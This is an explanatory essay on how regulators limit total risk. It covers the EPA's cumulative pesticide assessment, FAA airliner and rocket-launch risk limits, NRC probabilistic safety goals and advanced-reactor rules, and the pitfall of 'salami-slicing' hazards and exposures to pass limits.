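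The EPA completed this assessment in 2006 and concluded that the remaining uses of organophosphates, taken together, met the safety standard. Manufacturers had already given up several major uses. In 1999 they gave up the use of methyl parathion on most fruit and many vegetables, and in 2000 they agreed to end nearly all household uses of chlorpyrifos and to phase out diazinon in homes and gardens. These withdrawals reduced the combined exposure that the EPA assessed. But they followed reviews of individual chemicals, so they are better evidence for adding up exposure from all the uses of one pesticide than for adding up exposure from a whole family of pesticides.

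### Who can control the total

One objection to all such limits is that no operator controls every risk a person faces. The owner of a chemical plant cannot make a neighbouring plant safer, and may not know what is stored there. British law largely reflects this. HSE holds companies responsible only for risks that they can control, or whose consequences they can reduce, through how they run their business. If a company replaces a bulk tank with drums, the neighbours are safer but the workers who handle the drums are at greater risk. HSE counts that added risk against the change only as far as the company controls it.

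HSE had similar trouble with the risk of a major accident across the country. In 1992 it thought there must be some maximum number of reactors that the public would tolerate, but found that number difficult or impossible to specify. Reactors would come up for approval one at a time, perhaps proposed by competing utilities, and nobody knew how risky future designs would be. HSE therefore applied its limit to each plant.

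A regulator can control the total by adding up the sources and giving each operator a share, so the operators do not have to. A nuclear site can comply with a constraint of 0.3 mSv without knowing about nearby sites. The EPA can manage a risk cup because every pesticide needs its approval. For radiation workers who move between employers, British rules require a passbook that records their doses, so the next employer knows how much of the limit each worker has used.

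HSE's advice on new housing near chemical sites has a similar effect, though for a different reason. For most housing developments, HSE advises against granting permission if the risk of death to a hypothetical resident is above 10 in a million a year, a tenth of the limit for the public. HSE can be this strict because refusing permission costs much less than making an existing site safer. A resident at that level would still have most of the limit left for risks from other sources.

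The technician at the chemical plant has no such protection outside her job. If she also repairs roofs for another employer at weekends, each employer must reduce the risks it controls, but neither has to add the other's risks to its own.

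## Dividing a total limit among hazards in aircraft and rocket launches

A regulator can limit a machine's total risk by giving each hazard a fixed share of the limit, or by adding up the risks from all the hazards and limiting the sum. The FAA uses fixed shares for airliner systems and limits the sum for commercial rocket launches.

### One in a billion for each failure condition

Airliner certification considers failure conditions, which are the effects that one or more failures have on the aircraft and the people in it, such as the loss of all pitch control. A failure condition is catastrophic if it would kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft. US rules require every catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular (AC 25.1309-1B) on how manufacturers can comply, defines this as an average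 probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, or less.

The figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators reasoned as follows:

1. A severe accident happens about once per million flight hours.
2. About 10% of severe accidents result from hazards in the aircraft's systems.
3. All catastrophic failure conditions together should therefore have a probability of no more than 1 in 10 million per flight hour.
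4. If an aircraft has no more than 100 such conditions, each can have an equal share, which is 1 in a billion.

The British originally meant to limit the total in step 3. While certifying Concorde, they found that analysing every hazard to check this total was, in the FAA's words, "an onerous and somewhat impractical task". They added step 4 to avoid this analysis. The FAA adopted the approach in its first circular on the subject, in 1982.

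The current circular does not justify the figure of 100, for example with a count from a real aircraft. An older European counterpart, *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, describes the number as assumed "arbitrarily", because nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets the total without analysing all its systems together. The FAA defends the one-in-a-billion limit by its results. It has kept the values derived for Concorde because aircraft designed using these values and fail-safe principles continue to be acceptably safe in service. That is a fair argument for the method as a whole, but it provides little evidence about the number of catastrophic conditions, because an aircraft with 300 of them could have an excellent record if most were far less likely than the limit.

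### If there are 300 conditions

Suppose an airliner has 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at its limit. Their combined probability is 3 in 10 million per flight hour, three times the British target. A fleet flying 10 million hours a year would have three such accidents a year on average, instead of the one expected at the target.

The total could be higher still, because the FAA counts a calculated probability of up to three times the limit as "on the order of" one in a billion.

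| Catastrophic conditions | Total if each is at 1 in a billion | Total if each is at 3 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 3 in 10 million |
| 300 | 3 in 10 million | 9 in 10 million |

The bottom right figure is close to 1 in a million, the rate of severe accidents from all causes that the British started from.

The circular does not require the manufacturer to add up the probabilities. To meet the FAA's objectives for catastrophic conditions, the manufacturer has to show that no single failure causes such a condition, that each condition is extremely improbable, and that it has dealt with significant hidden failures. It must also consider how systems affect each other and review its separate safety assessments together, but that review is meant to confirm that each condition meets its own requirement. The FAA adds that the numbers "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals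 or expectations". The limit for each condition came from a total of 1 in 10 million, but that total is therefore no longer a limit.

There is also no total limit for "hazardous" failure conditions, the next severity class down. A hazardous condition can kill a small number of people, and each one is limited to a probability of about 1 in 10 million per flight hour. A single hazardous condition at its limit is therefore as likely as 100 catastrophic conditions at their limits combined.

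The rule against single failures does not depend on how many hazards are counted. With narrow exceptions, a manufacturer cannot use a low probability to justify a design in which one failure leads to catastrophe. A calculated probability of one in a billion is also not enough if experience indicates that the condition can occur. These requirements may well explain much of the good safety record. If so, the record is weaker evidence for the numerical limit.

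### Three limits for one launch

For rocket launches, the FAA limits the expected number of casualties among the public. A casualty is anyone who suffers an injury of at least level 3 ("serious") on a six-level medical scale. The limit covers three hazards: falling or exploding debris, toxic release, and distant blast, a pressure wave that can shatter windows far from an explosion.

Suppose a rocket has a 1 in 20 chance of failing in flight (the figures are invented). A failure would cause an average of 0.001 casualties from debris, 0.0004 from toxic gas and 0.0002 from distant blast. Multiplying each by 1/20 gives 50, 20 and 10 expected casualties per million launches, or 80 in total.

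Until 2016, expendable rockets had to meet a separate limit of 30 per million for each hazard, so this rocket would have failed on debris. The FAA described the history of these limits in its proposal to change the rule (Federal Register, 2014). In 1999 it adopted the US Air Force's limit of 30 and applied it only to debris. In 2000 it proposed the same limit for all three hazards combined, but commenters objected that this was too low. The FAA's final rule in 2006 gave each hazard its own limit of 30, so the permitted total was 90, three times the total proposed in 2000.

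The FAA had considered a single, higher limit and thought assessing the total risk of a launch would be ideal. But it had no launch data to justify a higher figure, and it doubted that the three estimates could be added. A cautious analyst assumes that everyone is indoors when estimating injuries from flying glass, and that some people are outdoors when estimating injuries from a toxic cloud. Adding the two results would count some people as both indoors and outdoors at the same time.

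### Why the FAA combined them

The Federal Register proposal gives an example of the problem with separate limits. They allowed a launch with 30 expected casualties per million from each of three hazards, a total of 90, but prohibited one with 31 from debris and none from the other two, although its total risk was about a third as large.

Dividing the limit among hazards caused a practical problem for rocket launches, because one hazard often accounts for most of the risk. By 2014, every commercial mission to the International Space Station had needed a waiver from the collective limits. For a SpaceX launch in 2012, the Air Force estimated 98 to 121 expected casualties per million launches from debris, fewer than 10 from toxic release and essentially none from distant blast.

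The FAA also had answers to its earlier doubts. The Air Force had moved in 2010, after more than 5,000 launches under the old figure, to a limit of 100 per million for the three hazards combined, and NASA had adopted the same limit. The common injury scale made the estimates comparable, since a level 3 injury is equally serious whether gas or debris causes it. Analysts could use realistic assumptions about where people would be. Even if they did not, the FAA expected the error to be small, because conditions that increase one hazard usually reduce another.

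The FAA's final rule, *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016), replaced the three limits with a single limit of 1 in 10,000, or 100 per million. The FAA expresses this limit to one significant figure, so a total above 100 but below 150 per million rounds down to 1 in 10,000 and passes.

| Launch (expected casualties per million) | Debris | Toxic release | Distant blast | Total | Three limits of 30 | One limit of 1 in 10,000 |
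|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA example, risk evenly spread | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 | Passes | Passes |
| FAA example, debris only | 31 | 0 | 0 | 31 | Fails | Passes |
| Invented rocket | 50 | 20 | 10 | 80 | Fails | Passes |
| SpaceX 2012, high estimate | 121 | Under 10 | About 0 | Under about 131 | Fails | Passes after rounding |
| Second invented rocket | 60 | 60 | 40 | 160 | Fails | Fails |

The new limit is looser, since any launch that met all three old limits had a total of at most 90 and so also meets the new one. The stated limit on the total rose by 11%. With rounding, the permitted total rose by up to 66%, and a single hazard can now reach almost five times its old limit.

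### The argument over rounding

ACTA, a company that analyses launch risks, supported adding the hazards together but objected to the rounding. It argued that the difference between 100 and 149 was "real and significant" and that the FAA was in effect setting its limit 50% above Air Force and NASA practice.

The FAA replied that risk estimates are too uncertain for a second significant digit to be meaningful. Under one standard method, a new rocket that has flown twice without failing has an estimated failure probability of 28%, and there is about a 20% chance that the true figure is at least twice as high. Even for the Delta II, which had nine failures in 227 launches, sound methods gave estimates of its failure probability from under 2% to over 4%.

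The risk estimates are uncertain, but that doesn't explain why the launch operator should get the benefit of the doubt. ACTA suggested a limit of 9 in 100,000, which also has one significant figure and would have allowed totals up to about 95 per million. The FAA rejected this as implying too much precision, yet its own rule allows a launch at 149 per million and requires a waiver for one at 151. Any limit will separate launches whose risks nobody can tell apart, so the regulator still has to choose where to set it.

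The evidence for 100 per million is also limited. In 2014 the FAA pointed to more than 100 government launches and reentries with predicted risks well above that figure, none of which caused a casualty. But 100 launches at 100 per million have 0.01 expected casualties in total, and even at ten times the risk, there would probably be none. ACTA called the success of the few missions flown under waivers statistically irrelevant. In the final rule, the FAA relied on the judgement of the Air Force and NASA, and on a law that lets it regulate only as far as public safety requires. It said it was not relying on a small number of successes.

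### One person's risk, and the present rule

The 2016 rule combined the hazards for the public as a whole but not for each individual. For expendable rockets, the FAA kept an individual risk limit of 1 in a million per launch for each of the three hazards, so one person could face a total risk of 3 in a million. For reusable vehicles, the individual limit was already 1 in a million for the whole mission. ACTA pointed out the inconsistency, and the FAA answered that changing it was outside the scope of the rule.

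The FAA has since removed it. *Streamlined Launch and Reentry License Requirements* (2020) replaced four sets of rules with one, Part 450, and the FAA (2026) announced in March that all launch and reentry licensing now falls under it. As of August 2026, the eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* keeps the collective limit of 1 in 10,000 and applies the individual limit of 1 in a million to the three hazards combined. This individual limit is a third of the total risk that the 2016 rule allowed for a person near an expendable launch.

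The total excludes some risks. People working at neighbouring launch sites have a separate collective limit of 2 in 10,000, aircraft have their own protection, and the FAA judges any fourth hazard case by case. Reentry from orbit has a separate limit of 1 in 10,000, because the operator checks the vehicle's health in orbit before deciding to bring it down. ACTA pointed out that neither limit covers a vehicle that fails this check and later falls out of orbit uncontrolled. The FAA agreed, but said the law allows it to license only deliberate reentries. The FAA can also waive its requirements for individual operations, as it did for SpaceX's Starship in 2024.

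The expected number of casualties can be low even when a rare accident could cause very many, so eCFR § 450.101 also sets a requirement for high-consequence events. An operator can meet it by being able to abort the flight, by showing that any foreseeable failure would cause no more than 0.001 expected casualties if it happened, or by demonstrating that the vehicle is reliable enough.

### Fixed shares or a limit on the sum

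Fixed shares are easier to check because a company that designs an airliner's brakes can show that each failure condition meets its limit without knowing about the flight controls. But the total risk stays within its limit only if the assumed number of failure conditions is high enough or most conditions are well below their limits. Where radiation sources overlap, regulators can also use each person's total dose limit, but the airliner rule has no such second check.

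Fixed shares also prevent one part of a system from using the margin left by safer parts. Suppose 99 catastrophic conditions each have a probability of 1 in 100 billion per flight hour, and one has a probability of 1 in 100 million. The total is about 1.1 in 100 million, roughly a ninth of the British target. The aircraft still doesn't meet the requirement, because one condition is ten times its limit. A launch operator could use the margin from the other hazards to offset that one.

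To do so, the operator needs a model of the whole launch. CustomsMobile's *§ 450.115* reproduces the requirement that the analysis cover all reasonably foreseeable failures of safety-critical systems and account for known uncertainties. An error in the model can affect the whole sum. If the invented rocket's chance of failure is 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 20, the risk from each of the three hazards doubles and the total rises from 80 to 160 per million.

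When a limit applies to the total risk, changing how one hazard is analyzed can also allow more risk from another. In October 2026, the US Department of Transportation announced a proposal that distant-blast analyses should cover only existing locations where people could be at risk, not hypothetical ones, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sean Duffy Unveils 5 FAA Rules to Streamline Space Licensing*. This may well make the estimates more realistic. But if it lowers a launch's calculated blast risk, the operator can accept more risk from debris without making the rocket any safer. If each of the three hazards had its own limit, a lower blast estimate would not affect the debris limit.

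Launch operators have only three main hazards to add, whereas an airliner may have hundreds of failure conditions. Even so, aircraft manufacturers could go beyond the FAA's requirements by using Boole's inequality to add the probabilities they already calculate for many catastrophic conditions. The total would be incomplete because the FAA accepts purely qualitative assessments for some simple, conventional systems. But manufacturers could at least count their catastrophic conditions and check whether there are more than 100.

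## Plant-wide risk goals in nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers calculate a plant's total risk, although a reactor can go wrong in far more ways than a rocket launch. They use probabilistic safety assessment (PSA) and can compare the results with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) goals for the whole plant.

### How a PSA produces a total

An analyst starts with initiating events, the faults and outside shocks that disturb a running reactor, such as a burst pipe or a loss of grid power. For each one, she draws an event tree, which branches at every safeguard according to whether the safeguard works or fails. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence. Its frequency is the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the probability of each success or failure along the path. Each probability must account for earlier events on the path, since an electric pump, for example,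 will not run if the power has failed.

The probabilities come from fault trees. A fault tree starts with the failure of a safeguard and works backwards to the broken parts, human errors and maintenance outages that could cause it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reactor has two emergency diesel generators, either of which can supply enough power, and each has a 0.02 probability of failing. The probability that both fail independently is 0.0004. The analyst adds 0.0006 for causes that would stop both, such as contaminated fuel, which gives 0.001 for the loss of all emergency power.

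With three initiating events, the full calculation might look like this:

| Initiating event | Events per year | What fails next, with its probability | Core damage per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of outside power | 0.02 | Both diesels (0.001), and nobody restores outside power in time (0.5) | 10 |
| Loss of outside power | 0.02 | The diesels work, but the backup feedwater pumps (0.0005) and last-resort cooling (0.1) fail | 1 |
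| Loss of normal feedwater | 0.1 | Backup feedwater pumps (0.0005) and last-resort cooling (0.1) | 5 |
| Small pipe break | 0.001 | Emergency injection of water (0.004) | 4 |
| Total | | | 20 |

The core damage frequency is therefore 20 per million reactor-years, or one accident per 50,000 years of operation. The analyst can add the sequences' frequencies because no accident follows two sequences. For example, the diesels fail in one of the first two rows and work in the other.

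The table also shows which safeguards matter most. The backup feedwater pumps appear in two sequences with a combined frequency of 6 per million, so halving their failure probability would lower the total by 3 per million. An engineer who looked only at the loss of outside power would count only 0.5 of that reduction.

Engineers call this a Level 1 PSA. A Level 2 PSA tracks radioactive material released from the damaged core, and a Level 3 PSA estimates the harm to people. If the containment building failed early in 1 of every 20 core damage accidents, the reactor would have one large early release per million reactor-years.

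Adding average frequencies gives the correct average total, but multiplying average probabilities does not always give the correct average probability of a joint failure. Suppose two identical pumps have the same unknown failure probability, which the analyst thinks has a 90% chance of being 0.002 and a 10% chance of being 0.082. The average is 0.01, and squaring it gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that both pumps fail. The correct average is 0.9 × 0.002² + 0.1 × 0.082², or almost 7 in 10,000, because an estimate that is too low for one pump is also too low for the other. In *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (Regulatory Guide 1.174, 2018), the NRC expects operators to account for this effect or show that it does not matter to the decision.

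### From a neighbour's risk to a reactor's total

Until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, no method existed for calculating the risk of an American power reactor. Regulators instead imagined severe accidents, made cautious assumptions about them and required designs that could withstand them. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, describes several attempts to set a numerical limit on risk. In 1973 government staff suggested a limit of one serious accident per million reactor-years, defining a serious accident as one that exceeded the radiation doses in the rules on where reactors may be built. Three years later the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a body of independent experts, proposed the same number but defined a serious accident as one about as harmful as the crash of a mid-sized airliner. The second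 proposal was looser because smaller releases no longer counted towards the limit.

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the committee urged the NRC to adopt numerical goals, and in 1980 it offered a trial set that included a goal of no more than 100 large-scale fuel melts per million reactor-years. It doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that melts were much rarer than that, given sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures. It also proposed a limit on how often a melt should lead to a large release, so that safety would not rest entirely on preventing melts.

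The NRC issued its final Safety Goal Policy Statement in 1986. Its two numerical objectives, restated in an NRC paper from 2000, are based on the other risks a plant's neighbours already face. An average person near the plant should face a risk of prompt death from reactor accidents of at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer. Americans' risk of accidental death was about 5 in 10,000 a year, and their risk of dying of cancer was about 2 in 1,000. The objectives are therefore about 5 in 10 million a year for prompt death and 2 in 1 million a year for fatal cancer.

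The policy was not a regulation, and checking it directly takes a Level 3 PSA, with assumptions about weather, population and evacuation. The NRC therefore uses two simpler measures:

| Measure | What it counts | Benchmark per million reactor-years | Risk it stands in for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage frequency | Accidents that damage the reactor core | 100 | Cancer deaths |
| Large early release frequency | Rapid releases before emergency measures can protect the neighbours | 10 | Prompt deaths |

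The invented reactor, at 20 and 1, meets both benchmarks. The benchmarks also appear to be much stricter than the goals behind them. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, compared the benchmarks with the goals using the NRC's more recent studies of how severe accidents develop, and found margins of at least a factor of about 70.

A plant can meet both goals and still make a region uninhabitable, because the goals limit only the risk of death. In 1980 the advisory committee discussed the loss of farmland or an important aquifer but proposed no limit for it. Since the Fukushima accident of 2011, which displaced many thousands of people, Japan's regulator has used an interim measure that limits releases of caesium-137, a long-lived soil contaminant.

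### How much a change may add

Suppose the operator of an existing plant wants to test a group of valves less often. This saves money and slightly raises the chance that a valve will fail when the plant needs it. Regulatory Guide 1.174 sets out how the NRC judges such a request:

| Increase in core damage frequency (per million reactor-years) | Increase in large early release frequency (per million reactor-years) | NRC response |
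|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | Under 0.1 | Considers the change without requiring a calculation of the plant's total |
| 1 to 10 | 0.1 to 1 | Considers the change only if the plant's totals are below 100 and 10 |
| Over 10 | Over 1 | Would not normally consider the change |

A change has to satisfy the guidelines for both measures. It must also preserve safety margins and defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection so that the public does not depend on any one of them. The NRC chose to allow only small increases in risk, rather than let operators add risk until they reached the legal minimum of "adequate protection", because the calculations are uncertain and new safety problems continue to emerge even in a mature industry.

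The boundaries are deliberately approximate. An operator whose change falls just over a boundary can argue that the estimate overstates the risk or that the change has benefits not included in the calculation. Reviewers look more closely at any change near a boundary.

An operator can also submit several changes together, and the NRC judges their combined effect as well as each change. A reduction in risk elsewhere can offset an increase, but only within limits. The operator should not offset an increase in risk from fairly likely events, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, with a reduction in risk from unlikely ones, such as earthquakes.

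The guide relies on tracking to handle successive changes. Ideally the operator's PSA already includes every earlier change. If it does not, the new request should list each change submitted to the NRC but not yet added to the PSA, with its calculated effect, the equipment concerned and any promises that helped justify it. An operator close to the guidelines should also report the cumulative impact of its earlier changes and the trend in the plant's total risk.

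### A long run of very small increases

Suppose a plant starts with a core damage frequency of 50 per million reactor-years, and its operator makes a series of changes that each add 0.9. Every change is in the lowest band. The 56th takes the total past 100 per million reactor-years, and the 100th brings it to 140.

A series of larger changes would reach the limit. If each added 9, the total would be 104 after six, and the guide would rule out a seventh at the latest. At that total, the NRC would not normally consider a change that added 5, but it could still consider changes that added 0.9 each, one after another.

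Tracking makes this drift easier to see but does not automatically stop it. Once the operator updates its PSA, the earlier changes leave the list and become part of the plant's starting total. The operator does not have to calculate that total for a very small increase. If there are signs that the total may be "considerably higher" than 100, the NRC wants the operator to look for ways to reduce it, and may ask why the operator should not do so. This gives a reviewer good grounds to refuse the next change, but the guide doesn't define "considerably". A limit on the cumulative increase since a fixed date would cap the drift, but the guide doesn't set one.

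The guide does not cover changes that operators may make without NRC approval. For example, operators of plants that have adopted the fire protection standard NFPA 805 may approve a fire-related change themselves if it adds less than 0.1 per million to core damage frequency and less than 0.01 per million to large early release frequency. A hundred such changes could add almost 10 per million to core damage frequency, close to the most that the NRC would normally consider for a single change.

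None of this shows that risk at real plants rises over time. Operators also add equipment and correct weaknesses, and under the guide they should use PSA to find risk reductions as well as savings. But the guide relies on the reviewer to stop a long run of small increases. An operator with a full PSA could easily detect such a run by comparing today's total risk with the total ten years ago.

### Two tests for advanced reactors

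Core damage frequency suits reactors with solid fuel and water cooling, but it means little for a design whose fuel is already dissolved in molten salt. For such reactors, US industry developed a method that measures the radiation dose from an accident, whatever happened inside the reactor, in a project it sponsored jointly with the US Department of Energy. *Use of PRA to Select Licensing Basis Events* (Fleming, Wallace and Afzali, 2018) summarises the method. The Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, published it as NEI 18-04, and the NRC endorsed it in 2020.

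The designer first groups similar accident sequences from the PSA into event sequence families. For each family, she works out how often it would occur at the whole plant and what dose a person at the site boundary would receive in the following 30 days. She then compares the family with a frequency-consequence target, which allows larger doses for rarer accidents:

| Frequency of the family (per plant-year) | Target dose at the site boundary |
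|---|---|
| 1 | 1 mSv |
| 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 mSv |
| 1 in 10,000 | 250 mSv |
| 1 in 2 million | 7,500 mSv |

The target slopes between these points. NEI 18-04 treats it as a guide for design and review, not as a sharp line between safe and unsafe.

The second test applies to all the families together and has three parts. Accidents and disturbances that expose someone at the plant boundary to more than 1 mSv should happen no more than once a year on average. The other two parts express the 1986 objectives as numbers. The average person within about a mile of the plant should face a prompt-death risk of at most 5 in 10 million a year, and the average person within ten miles should face a cancer risk of at most 2 in 1 million a year.

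The second test is necessary because families that each meet the target can together exceed the limit. Suppose a plant has 20 families that each occur once in 10,000 years and give a boundary dose of 250 mSv, which puts each one exactly on the target. Suppose also that the average person within ten miles would receive a tenth of that dose, or 25 mSv. At the HSE's estimate of 5 fatal cancers per 1,000 people exposed to 100 mSv, 25 mSv adds a 1.25 in 1,000 chance of fatal cancer. Each family then adds 0.125 in 1 million a year to the person's risk, and all 20 add 2.5 in 1 million a year, which is over the limit.

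Airliner certification has only the equivalent of the first test. In NEI 18-04, the limits on total risk rule out a design with too many families near the target. The target also prevents one high-risk family from using all the risk that the other families leave available under those limits. The totals stay the same if the designer divides one family into two.

### What Part 53 requires

The NRC has since written Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for advanced reactors. Part 53 is risk-informed, meaning it takes the probability of accidents into account. It is also performance-based, a term that the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) uses for rules that set a measurable outcome without prescribing how to reach it.

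PSA has a largely supporting role in the older licensing rules, but it is central to Part 53, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The NRC expects it to cover internal faults, external hazards, interactions among reactor modules, and risks from unfamiliar fuels and coolants. Applicants propose "comprehensive risk metrics", which measure the plant's overall risk, and the performance objectives the plant should meet.

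Part 53 therefore makes total risk a formal part of the licence application but has the applicant propose both the measure and the target. An applicant could choose the totals in NEI 18-04. This flexibility is useful when designs differ so much, but a developer has reason to prefer measures on which its design does well. How strictly Part 53 limits total risk will depend on what the NRC accepts in the first few applications.

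The final rule also omits the draft's requirement that operators keep public doses from routine discharges "as low as is reasonably achievable", which is close to Britain's ALARP test. K&L Gates reports that the NRC told commenters a reference to its existing radiation protection standards was sufficient. The president has ordered the NRC to reconsider the principle in those standards too. If the NRC drops it, an operator that meets the numerical limits will have less reason to reduce doses further.

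The NRC affirmed Part 53, which is optional, in March 2026. The rule took effect on 29 April, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. In July the NRC proposed a 553-page package of amendments to Part 53 and the older rules. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC's chairman hoped to have a final version before the commission around the end of the year or early in 2027. In October the NRC finalised a separate amendment that lets applicants reuse safety analyses and test data from federal demonstration reactors. Applicants must still identify any differences between the demonstration reactor and the commercial plant that could affect safety, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*.

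### Adding strong estimates to weak ones

Critics object that plant-wide totals mix good estimates with poor ones. Engineers have decades of records on pumps and valves, but much less evidence on how a fire would spread through a cable room or how a large earthquake would damage a particular building. Analysts also tend to study the largest risks in detail and make cautious assumptions about the rest, so they often overstate the smaller risks.

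Suppose a PSA estimates the frequency of core damage at 10 per million reactor-years from internal faults, 30 from fire and 40 from earthquakes. Internal faults appear to contribute an eighth of the total of 80. But if cautious assumptions have inflated the fire figure sixfold and the earthquake figure tenfold, the true values are 5 and 4, the total is 19, and internal faults account for more than half of it.

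Overestimating one risk can make a harmful change look beneficial. If the operator proposes two changes that together add 4 to the risk from internal faults and remove 6 from the calculated risk of fire, the total appears to fall by 2. But if the fire figure is six times too high, the fire risk really falls by only 1, and the total rises by 3.

The NRC acknowledges the problem but concludes that such differences "do not preclude combining results". The operator should know which estimates dominate the total and how realistic each one is, and should check whether other reasonable assumptions would change the decision. The guide refers operators to NUREG-1855, a longer NRC document on uncertainty, for methods.

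Separate limits for each type of hazard would avoid adding the risks together, but would leave the neighbours' total risk without a limit. It seems better to keep the sum and show each hazard's contribution beside it, with a note on how reliable each estimate is. Anyone reviewing the two changes above would then have an obvious reason to question the fire estimate.

Some risks have no estimate at all. For example, the NRC says that analysts cannot yet explicitly calculate how the performance of the organisation running the plant affects risk.

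### Several reactors on one site

Core damage frequency is also limited because it applies to a single reactor, while many sites have several. The tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi led to meltdowns in three of the site's six reactors, and hydrogen from one of them exploded in a neighbouring building. The historical rate of one core melt accident per 5,000 reactor-years counts Fukushima as a single accident. Counting each melted reactor separately raises the number of accidents from three to five, and the rate to about one per 3,000 reactor-years.

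Suppose a site has six reactors, each with a core damage frequency of 50 per million years, half the NRC's benchmark. The site can expect 300 damaged cores per million years. If 10 of each reactor's 50 come from earthquakes that always damage all six cores, the site has 240 accidents per million years that involve one reactor and 10 that involve all six. Six separate PSAs would give the right number of damaged cores, but they would not show that some accidents could leave the staff dealing with six damaged cores at once, perhaps with roads blocked and shared equipment out of action.

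Since Fukushima, the International Atomic Energy Agency has developed methods for assessing several reactors together by estimating how often an accident would damage any reactor on the site and how often it would damage two or more. NEI 18-04 also counts accidents per plant, and a plant can include several reactor modules.

The margin EPRI found is somewhat reassuring for older sites. If one reactor at the NRC's benchmarks poses at most a seventieth of the risk allowed by the safety goals, six would pose less than a tenth. But this assumes that six reactors would do six times the harm of one. An accident at all six could do more than six times the harm if it delayed the evacuation.

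Regulatory Guide 1.174 still measures increases in risk per reactor. If an operator makes the same change at all six reactors at a site, and each change adds 0.9 damaged cores per million years, the site's total rises by 5.4. Under the guide, these count as six very small increases, but an operator adding 5.4 at a single reactor would have to show that the plant's total is below 100.

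## Splitting hazards, exposures and missions to pass a limit

Salami-slicing is safety engineers' term for dividing a hazard, an exposure or a change into parts that each pass a limit the whole would fail, such as counting one change at six reactors as six very small increases. It can happen unintentionally, because engineers have to divide hazards to analyse them. But someone who wants an easier approval can make the same divisions, and nobody could tell from the log whether they were deliberate.

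### One fire, four entries

Take the patrol boat's battery again, with new invented figures. A failed sensor, a damaged cell, a faulty charger or seawater in the compartment could each start a fatal fire. Each cause produces 0.75 fires per 1,000 boats over their service lives, which makes 3 per 1,000 in total. The risk level under MIL-STD-882E's matrix depends on how many entries the engineer writes. The last column uses the acceptance authorities that Gill described:

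| Entries for the fire | Probability of each | Risk level of each | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 in 1,000 | High | Component acquisition executive |
| 3 equal entries | 1 in 1,000 | High | Component acquisition executive |
| 4 equal entries | 0.75 in 1,000 | Serious | Programme executive officer |
| 3,001 equal entries | Just under 1 in 1,000,000 | Medium | Programme manager |

The expected number of fires is the same in every row. Nobody would write 3,001 entries for one battery, but listing four causes separately is normal, and four entries are enough to keep the decision from reaching the most senior official.

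The split also lowers the rank of the users' representative who must concur, because 882E requires that person to be a peer of the accepting official.

The four entries don't break any rule in 882E. The standard defines a hazard as a "real or potential condition that could lead to" an accident, which fits both the battery overheating and the sensor failure that led to it. It does discourage splitting a hazard by mode, because the programme must assess each hazard across all the system's modes, such as operation, maintenance, storage and transport. An engineer who scored only the risk of a fire in port would leave out part of the hazard.

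She could also lower the risk level by changing the period over which the probability is stated, without adding an entry. If a boat serves for thirty years, a probability of 3 in 1,000 per service life is 1 in 10,000 per year, which is Remote, so the risk becomes Serious. The programme has to document its numerical definitions of probability, so a reviewer can at least find out which period she used.

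A programme can split tests in a similar way. According to Gill, it must review the risks before each test, or before a series of tests with the boat and surroundings in the same configuration. Her description therefore allows a programme to assess ten such sea trials separately or together. If each trial carries a 0.5 in 1,000 chance of a fatal fire, each is Serious when assessed alone, but the series has a combined chance of about 5 in 1,000, which is High.

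### Sharing out a dangerous task

An employer can divide the exposure instead of the hazard. In HSE's *Good practice and pitfalls in risk assessment*, the Health and Safety Laboratory describes common mistakes in industrial risk assessments, with 26 case studies. One mistake, which it calls salami slicing, is dividing the time spent on a dangerous task among several workers when estimating the risk.

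Suppose a yearly repair gives whoever does it a radiation dose of 100 mSv. One worker would receive five times the usual British annual limit of 20 mSv. If five workers each do a fifth of the repair, they all stay within the limit. But by HSE's estimate of the cancer risk from radiation, the repair causes an expected 0.005 deaths a year in both cases.

Rotation reduces the total harm only if harm rises faster than exposure. The table compares one worker who does a task for four hours a day with four workers who each do it for one hour. The figures are invented, and the single worker has an expected 0.004 injuries a year throughout.

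| How one worker's risk depends on hours | Possible example | One worker, four hours | Four workers, one hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to hours | Falls from a ladder | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Proportional to the square of hours | Mistakes caused by fatigue | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| No risk below two hours | Heat exhaustion | 0.004 | 0 |
| Same risk after any exposure | An allergy that brief contact can trigger | 0.004 | 0.016 |

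Rotation can also increase the total exposure. If a repair takes 60 minutes and each worker spends another 5 minutes walking through the contaminated area, one worker doing the whole job is exposed for 65 minutes. Four workers sharing the job are exposed for a total of 80 minutes, which is 23% longer. The replacements may also be less experienced.

Rotating workers through the repair is still a valid way to meet a limit on individual risk, because the limit exists to keep any one person from bearing too much. But a smaller share for each worker does not show that the task has become safer.

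That mistake can affect which safeguards the employer buys. A shield that halves the dose from the repair would prevent an expected 0.025 deaths over ten years, which is worth £25,000 at HSE's 2001 figure of £1 million per death. An assessor who considers only one of the five workers would value the shield at £5,000 and might reject it. The employer can avoid this by recording the total dose for the task as well as each worker's share.

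### Two limits for one Starship flight

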